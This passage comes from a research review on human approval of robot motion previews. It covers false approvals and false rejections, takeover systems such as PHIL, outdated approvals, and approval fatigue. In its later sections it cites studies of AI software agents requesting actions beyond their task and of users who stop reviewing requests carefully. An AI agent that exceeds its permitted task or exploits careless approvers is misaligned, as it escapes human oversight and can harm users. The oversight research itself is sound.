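AutoIntervene's perfect score comes from a small test of one task. It didn't interrupt any of the ten undisturbed runs, but the true interruption rate could still be as high as 26%. Tang and Zhi also counted a handover as timely if it came up to three seconds after the failed grasp, so the method didn't necessarily prevent the first mistake. Its benefit for training is clearer. After two rounds of learning from the operators' corrections, average success on seven tasks rose from 30.9% to 80.0%, compared with 68.6% when people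 decided for themselves when to intervene.

AutoIntervene checks the policy's motions against the policy's past successes, which may include motions that the approver would refuse. If the training data contain both rim and side grasps, a rim grasp can pass even when she has just approved a side grasp. Engineers could instead compare each chunk with the approved path and stop the arm if the two diverge. That would catch a switch to the rim, but it would also prevent useful corrections when the cup moved.

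### When the scene changes after approval

If someone moves the cup while the approver is studying the preview, the gripper will close on nothing. Auriga's position check would still pass, and only the width of the gripper's opening or a new image would reveal the problem. Without a separate safety system, the arm also wouldn't stop for a person reaching across the counter.

Auriga pauses the simulation during the review so that nothing changes. Its episodes took an average of 18.8 minutes, with about 48 calls to the model, and a real kitchen would change in that time. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) raises the same concern about AI models that play video games. If the game pauses while the model thinks, the model's score may not predict how well it would play when the game keeps running. Auriga's 57.7% may likewise overstate how well it would do in a moving scene.

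Other systems have this delay on real robots or are expected to. D-World's planner takes three to six minutes per decision, and rebuilding the scene took about 20 minutes in one trial, so Wen and Wang limit D-World to slow tasks in which little moves on its own. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) describes a robot system that plans for about ten seconds before moving, but the paper lists even this delay as a limitation around people. The system can also fail when an object slips or the scene changes after planning.

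Checking again just before the robot moves would catch some of these changes. The excavator software rechecks the machine's joints and the operator's permission. A kitchen robot would also need a new image of the cup and the glass, and should request approval again if either had moved.

Approval can also become outdated while the robot is moving. In Heydari Shahna and colleagues' simulations, the operator sometimes closed a dumping site after the excavator had started. Without further checks, the excavator dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil there. With checks every hundredth of a second, it dumped nothing if the site closed before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres if the site closed during dumping.

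Stopping safely also takes planning. When the software froze the target position while the loaded arm was swinging, the arm swung back by as much as 24.9°. A planned stop reduced the swing-back to 0.05°, but the arm could travel up to 33° before coming to rest, and the approver had not previewed that movement. Calculating the planned stop typically took 142 milliseconds. The simulation paused during the calculation, but a real excavator would keep moving.

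Another approach holds the robot to a destination and lets it adjust the route. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes software that calculates each new waypoint from the arm's latest measured position. The software stops the arm if it moves away from the target twice in a row or stops making progress. Recalculating lets the arm recover from a small disturbance, but someone who approved a path around the wine glass could no longer be sure the arm would follow it.

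Engineers can also split the job into shorter movements that are approved separately. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) notes that consulting an AI model too often wastes time, while waiting too long can leave the robot following a plan that no longer works. The same applies to a human approver. If she approves the 20-second cup job in four parts and takes three seconds over each, she adds 12 seconds, but the arm never follows an old plan for more than about five seconds. One of the breaks should come just before the grasp, when a new image can show whether the cup has moved.

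## What a preview changes in the approver's decision

Splitting the cup job into four approvals helps only if the approver refuses the motions that would go wrong and approves the rest. She has to read each path correctly, which people did more often with a headset than with a monitor in Rosen and colleagues' collision test. She also has to decide how much doubt justifies a refusal, and keep checking previews even after dozens have turned out fine.

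### False approvals and false rejections

A false approval is accepting a motion that would fail, and a false rejection is refusing one that would succeed. The false approval rate is the share of all bad motions that the approver accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of all good motions that she refuses.

Suppose a robot previews 100 motions, of which 80 would succeed and 20 would fail. The table shows four possible approvers.

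| Approver | Good motions accepted | Bad motions accepted | Success rate of accepted motions | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Judges well | 72 | 2 | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Refuses when in any doubt | 36 | 1 | 97% | 5% | 55% |

Success rates alone don't distinguish the coin-tosser from the person who accepts everything, or the good judge from the one who refuses more than half of the good motions. The success rate also rises when the robot improves. If 95 of the 100 motions were good, an approver who never looked at a preview would reach 95%.

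A high rate of false rejections can be sensible. If a broken wine glass is 20 times as bad as a needless request for a new plan, the approver should reject any plan whose chance of failure, p, is above about 5%, the point where 20p = 1 − p.

To measure the rates of false approvals and false rejections, researchers have to know what the refused motions would have done. Wang and colleagues knew because they had scripted every movement in their shape-sorting study. They counted missed corrections, which correspond to false approvals, and unnecessary corrections, which correspond to false rejections. But their participants watched the arm itself, without a preview. Studies of previews have mostly measured outcomes other than these two rates.

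### Taking over before the mistake

Jiang and colleagues built PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a headset system that lets an operator take over when the policy's next 1.5 seconds of motion look wrong. Their main comparison changed both the display and the training method, but further experiments separated their effects.

A real arm had to pick up a banana, fold a towel, cook a carrot (by putting a pot on the stove, the carrot in the pot and the lid on), and open a drawer, put a lemon in it and close it. The researchers started with weak diffusion policies, trained on three demonstrations for the banana task and ten for each of the other three. Operators then corrected each policy in two sets of five runs. In one set, they watched the arm without a headset and stepped in when an error occurred or looked likely. In the other, they watched the previews.

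The researchers retrained the policies on each set in two ways. Plain imitation, as in HG-DAgger, teaches the policy to copy what the operator did. PHIL's preference method also uses what the policy would have done. While the operator steers, the policy keeps proposing chunks, and the software pairs each rejected chunk A⁻ with the 30 actions that the robot really made from the same starting point, A⁺. It leaves out the last chunk on display when she lets go of the trigger, because letting go counts as accepting it. Training then adds the penalty

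−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where ℓ is the policy's ordinary training error on a chunk and β sets how sharply the penalty responds. If the policy fits both chunks equally well, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the correction fits better by 2/β.

Each retrained policy had 25 attempts at its task. The table gives the success rates, with averages worked out from them.

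| Training | Corrections made | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Imitation | Without previews | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation | With previews | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Preference | Without previews | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference | With previews | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Imitation | Some of each | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
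| Preference | Some of each | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

With plain imitation, corrections made with previews gave no consistent gain. They helped on the lemon task, hurt on the towel task and made little or no difference on the other two. With the preference method, they gave better results on all four tasks. The gain was only two more successes in 25 attempts on the banana task, but six to eight on each of the others, or about two standard errors. The true uncertainty is larger, because each policy was trained on a set of five correction runs, and an unusually good or bad set would affect all 25 attempts.

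The last two rows come from two runs corrected with previews and three without. On this mixture, plain imitation did almost as well as the preference method did at its best, but the preference method ended up below the untrained starting point. The same previews can therefore look valuable or useless depending on how engineers train on the corrections.

None of these percentages measures the accuracy of approvals. When an operator took over, the arm never made the motion she had refused, so nobody found out whether it would have failed. She may have interrupted many good motions. Each needless takeover would still have given the policy a competent demonstration to learn from, so false rejections could have raised the success rates in the table.

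A separate count by Jiang and colleagues is indirect evidence that previews changed when operators intervened. They counted unnecessary recoveries, which are recovery movements the robot makes when nothing has gone wrong. Policies that had imitated corrections made without previews produced 214 in 120 successful runs, while policies that had imitated corrections made with previews produced 21 in 120 runs. Corrections made up similar shares of the training data in both cases. Operators with previews probably took over before the error, so their corrections contained fewer recoveries for the policy to copy. The count doesn't measure whether operators intervened in the right runs.

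### A one-second forecast for a simulated car

An earlier system used forecasts in much the same way. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) had five university students with driving licences supervise a car in a driving simulator. The students first practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. A line of dots, redrawn every second, showed the car's predicted path over the next second. A student who saw trouble ahead took over with a game controller.

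After 10,000 steps of training, the car completed 76% of test drives. The next best method, an older one called PVP, reached 46%. The students had steered for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% under PVP.

These results also reflect the training method. When a student took over, the car was trained as if she would also prefer her action to the car's at the next few forecast positions, even though the car never reached them. In other tests, a trained neural network stood in for the student. Under every training method, it took control whenever the forecast showed a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving. The new method still reached 80% success, compared with 56% for PVP. When the researchers kept the forecasts but trained the car only to imitate the corrections, success fell to 42%, so forecasts alone can't account for the gain.

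Cai and colleagues also found that a refusal applies to only part of a preview. Success was highest when they extended each correction four steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. Extending corrections further eventually lowered success because the student's steering no longer suited the later positions. Similarly, when an approver refuses the cup's path, her refusal doesn't show whether she objected to the grasp or to the last few centimetres beside the wine glass.

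The software also assumed in its forecast that the car would repeat its current action for the whole second, although the policy chose a new action at every step. The dots could therefore show a crash that the next steering command would have avoided. Taking over then would be a false rejection, but it could still produce useful training data. The forecast's accuracy mattered surprisingly little for training. With the neural network supervising, the method still outperformed the competing methods on the driving task after the researchers added random errors of up to 25% to the forecast. A preview that someone relies on to keep a cup away from a glass would need to be more accurate.

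Cai and colleagues say their display greatly reduces the mental effort of supervising, and Jiang and colleagues say the same of theirs, but neither team measured that effort.

### Finding the fault in a replay

Two studies asked people directly whether a robot's plan would succeed. In *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Gad (2024) had four people watch a virtual arm simulate stacking a real red cube on a real blue one. The arm couldn't move the cubes, so coloured slabs marked where each one would end up. Text panels described the planned steps. Each person judged ten runs, three correct and seven with a planted fault. In some of the faulty runs the gripper opened too early or never closed, and in another the plan left out a grasp.

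The participants identified 97% of the failures and were equally good at naming what had gone wrong. Four people judged seven faults each, making only 28 judgements, so they presumably missed one. Gad reports that they also recognised the correct runs, but even if they made no mistakes in those 12 judgements, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as 22%.

In the most difficult fault, the arm swapped the cubes and built a tidy stack in the wrong order, while the panels described the right one. It looked like a success at first, and people noticed the mistake only when they replayed the actions and compared them with the panels. This is a good argument for letting an approver replay a preview before the robot moves. A live supervisor doesn't have that option when the display changes every half second.

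Gad concludes that the display significantly improved people's understanding of the robot, but nobody judged the runs without it. Participants said they would probably have missed the failures without the display, which is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide. The faults were also visible in the replay, and all four participants would have missed a cup that slipped only in reality.

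A larger study, *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026), did include a comparison. Its 93 participants predicted whether a robot's plan would succeed after watching either a video of the scanned scene or a video of the plan running in a simulated copy of it. The simulation significantly improved their accuracy, by up to 18%, on plans that broke one of the robot's basic limits. In one example, a one-armed robot picked up a mug and then tried to open the fridge. People easily overlook that the robot's only hand is full because they are used to having two.

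This gain came partly from written warnings, since the simulator could display an error message when a step was impossible. On the other questions, every step worked and people had to judge whether a tower of blocks ended up in the right order. Accuracy rose there too, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. An approver checking whether the cup will end up where she wants it faces this second kind of question.

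Four of the five plans in the study were failures. Someone who answered "failure" every time would have scored 80%, so the results provide very little evidence about false rejections.

### Feeling in control and deciding well

Over-reliance means accepting a robot's motions more readily than its performance justifies. A preview could encourage over-reliance by making the robot seem more dependable without helping the approver find errors.

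*SHRIMP* offers some evidence of such a gap. In a test of this tabletop robot planner, 35 people each used three versions of the interface. One hid the list of planned steps, another showed it, and the third also let people step through the plan and edit it. All three let people run the plan in simulation, so the experiment tested the list and the editing tools rather than the moving preview.

People felt more in control with the editable plan (rated 3.50) than with no plan (3.15), and they found the robot easier to understand. But they did not complete significantly more of tasks such as putting the bowl, cup and spoon in the right places. They had ten minutes per version and could score only zero to three, so a modest benefit might have gone unnoticed. Seeing the plan without being able to edit it made no significant difference to perceived control or understanding.

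The extra detail also came with a higher reported workload, which was 37.9 out of 100 with the editable plan and 29.9 with the view-only one. The difference was significant only in the easiest task, clearing the table, where several of the controls seemed unnecessary.

Other studies have measured trust with questionnaires. In *ReachVox* (2025), a virtual reality display of where a robot arm could reach raised people's overall trust score, but not their rating of the robot's motion. Participants in Newbury and colleagues' handover study said that seeing the planned grasp increased their trust. They felt about equally safe whether the robot had located the cube correctly or was off by 10 cm. That may have been reasonable, because the display let them correct for the error, but it shows that feeling safe is a poor indicator of the robot's accuracy. Some people found a slightly misaligned graphic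 distracting when the robot's estimate was right.

People don't always make better decisions with a robot they rate more highly. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot scouted locations for threats and reported in text. People rated the robot more highly when it was always right, but they didn't necessarily make better decisions once the quality of its advice was taken into account. When the robot's camera was faulty, better explanations were associated with better decisions. Newbury and colleagues' display also helped most when the robot was wrong. A preview may therefore help most when the robot makes errors that the approver can see and correct.

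*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approvals for software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer), cites a finding by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that displays of an agent's steps that helped people find errors faster could also give them false confidence. It is still unclear whether robot previews do the same, because none of the robot studies here measured both trust and false approvals with and without a preview.

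### After the fortieth preview

Wang and colleagues' participants each supervised 64 movements. They missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, so practice seems to have outweighed any fatigue. But the session was short, the participants believed their pay depended on the robot's success, and the robot failed often enough to keep them busy. A kitchen robot that asks for four approvals per job would reach 64 approvals in 16 jobs, and most of them might be routine.

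The closest evidence on long runs of approvals comes from software agents that ask permission before changing files or running commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A growing record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines rather than trust, which is a reason not to let a system use that record to decide what it may do without asking.

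*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A robot preview has the same weakness if it shows the gripper's path but not what happens to the cup.

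False approvals can be common even without long exposure to permission requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 96 of the 238 requested actions that went beyond the agent's task (40.3%). Each person saw only seven such actions, so fatigue probably explains little of this. The figure shouldn't be applied to robots, because a path through a wine glass is easier to recognise as a mistake than an excessive file permission. But it does show that asking a person for permission is a weak safeguard if they can't easily see what is wrong.

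Refusing can also lead to more requests. Suppose the robot has no good way to grasp the cup, so every motion it previews is bad. An approver who misses one bad motion in five, independently each time, has a 67% chance of accepting one within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). Stopping after two refusals to ask for help would reduce this to 36%.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for changes in an approver's acceptance rate as she tires, and moving people between tasks. The acceptance rate is ambiguous by itself, since it also rises when the robot gets better. Previews allow a more direct check, because the software could occasionally show a motion that is known to fail and count how often she accepts it. The robot would never make these motions, so the test would estimate her false approval rate without risking damage, although too many tests would add to her workload.

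### Drawing attention to doubtful moments

Designers can address much of this by requesting fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names approval fatigue as a central weakness of checking every action. Its alternatives include reviewing a plan before it starts, having the system show its uncertainty, and marking irreversible actions. In the cup example, the software might request approval only for the grasp and the movement past the wine glass, not for crossing the empty counter.

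*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. As Spot explored an outdoor area, participants responded to alerts by deciding whether it needed help and, if it did, placing a waypoint to guide it. At the same time, they had to check the labels Spot had given to objects it saw. This is closer to real work than a study in which the preview is the only thing to look at.

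Whether such alerts help depends partly on how many bad motions the approver would catch without them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 previews are bad, and that the software flags 45 of those along with 95 good ones. The approver then checks 140 previews instead of 1,000, and about a third of them are bad instead of one in 20. If she catches 80% of the bad ones she sees, she stops 36 of the 50. If she also caught 80% when checking all 1,000, she would stop 40, four more than with the alerts. But if checking all 1,000 tired her so much that she caught only 60%, she would stop 30. In this example, alerts help only if she would otherwise catch fewer than 72% of the bad motions.

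The five bad motions that the software doesn't flag are the main danger, because she never looks at them. They may be motions for which the policy's estimated uncertainty is low. For example, Ben-Ami and colleagues' uncertainty estimate largely ignores other modes, so alerts based on it could miss a side grasp that might become a rim grasp. Clearance and irreversibility are safer grounds for an alert, because software can calculate how close the path comes to the glass and can flag the pouring of tea, regardless of the policy's estimated uncertainty.
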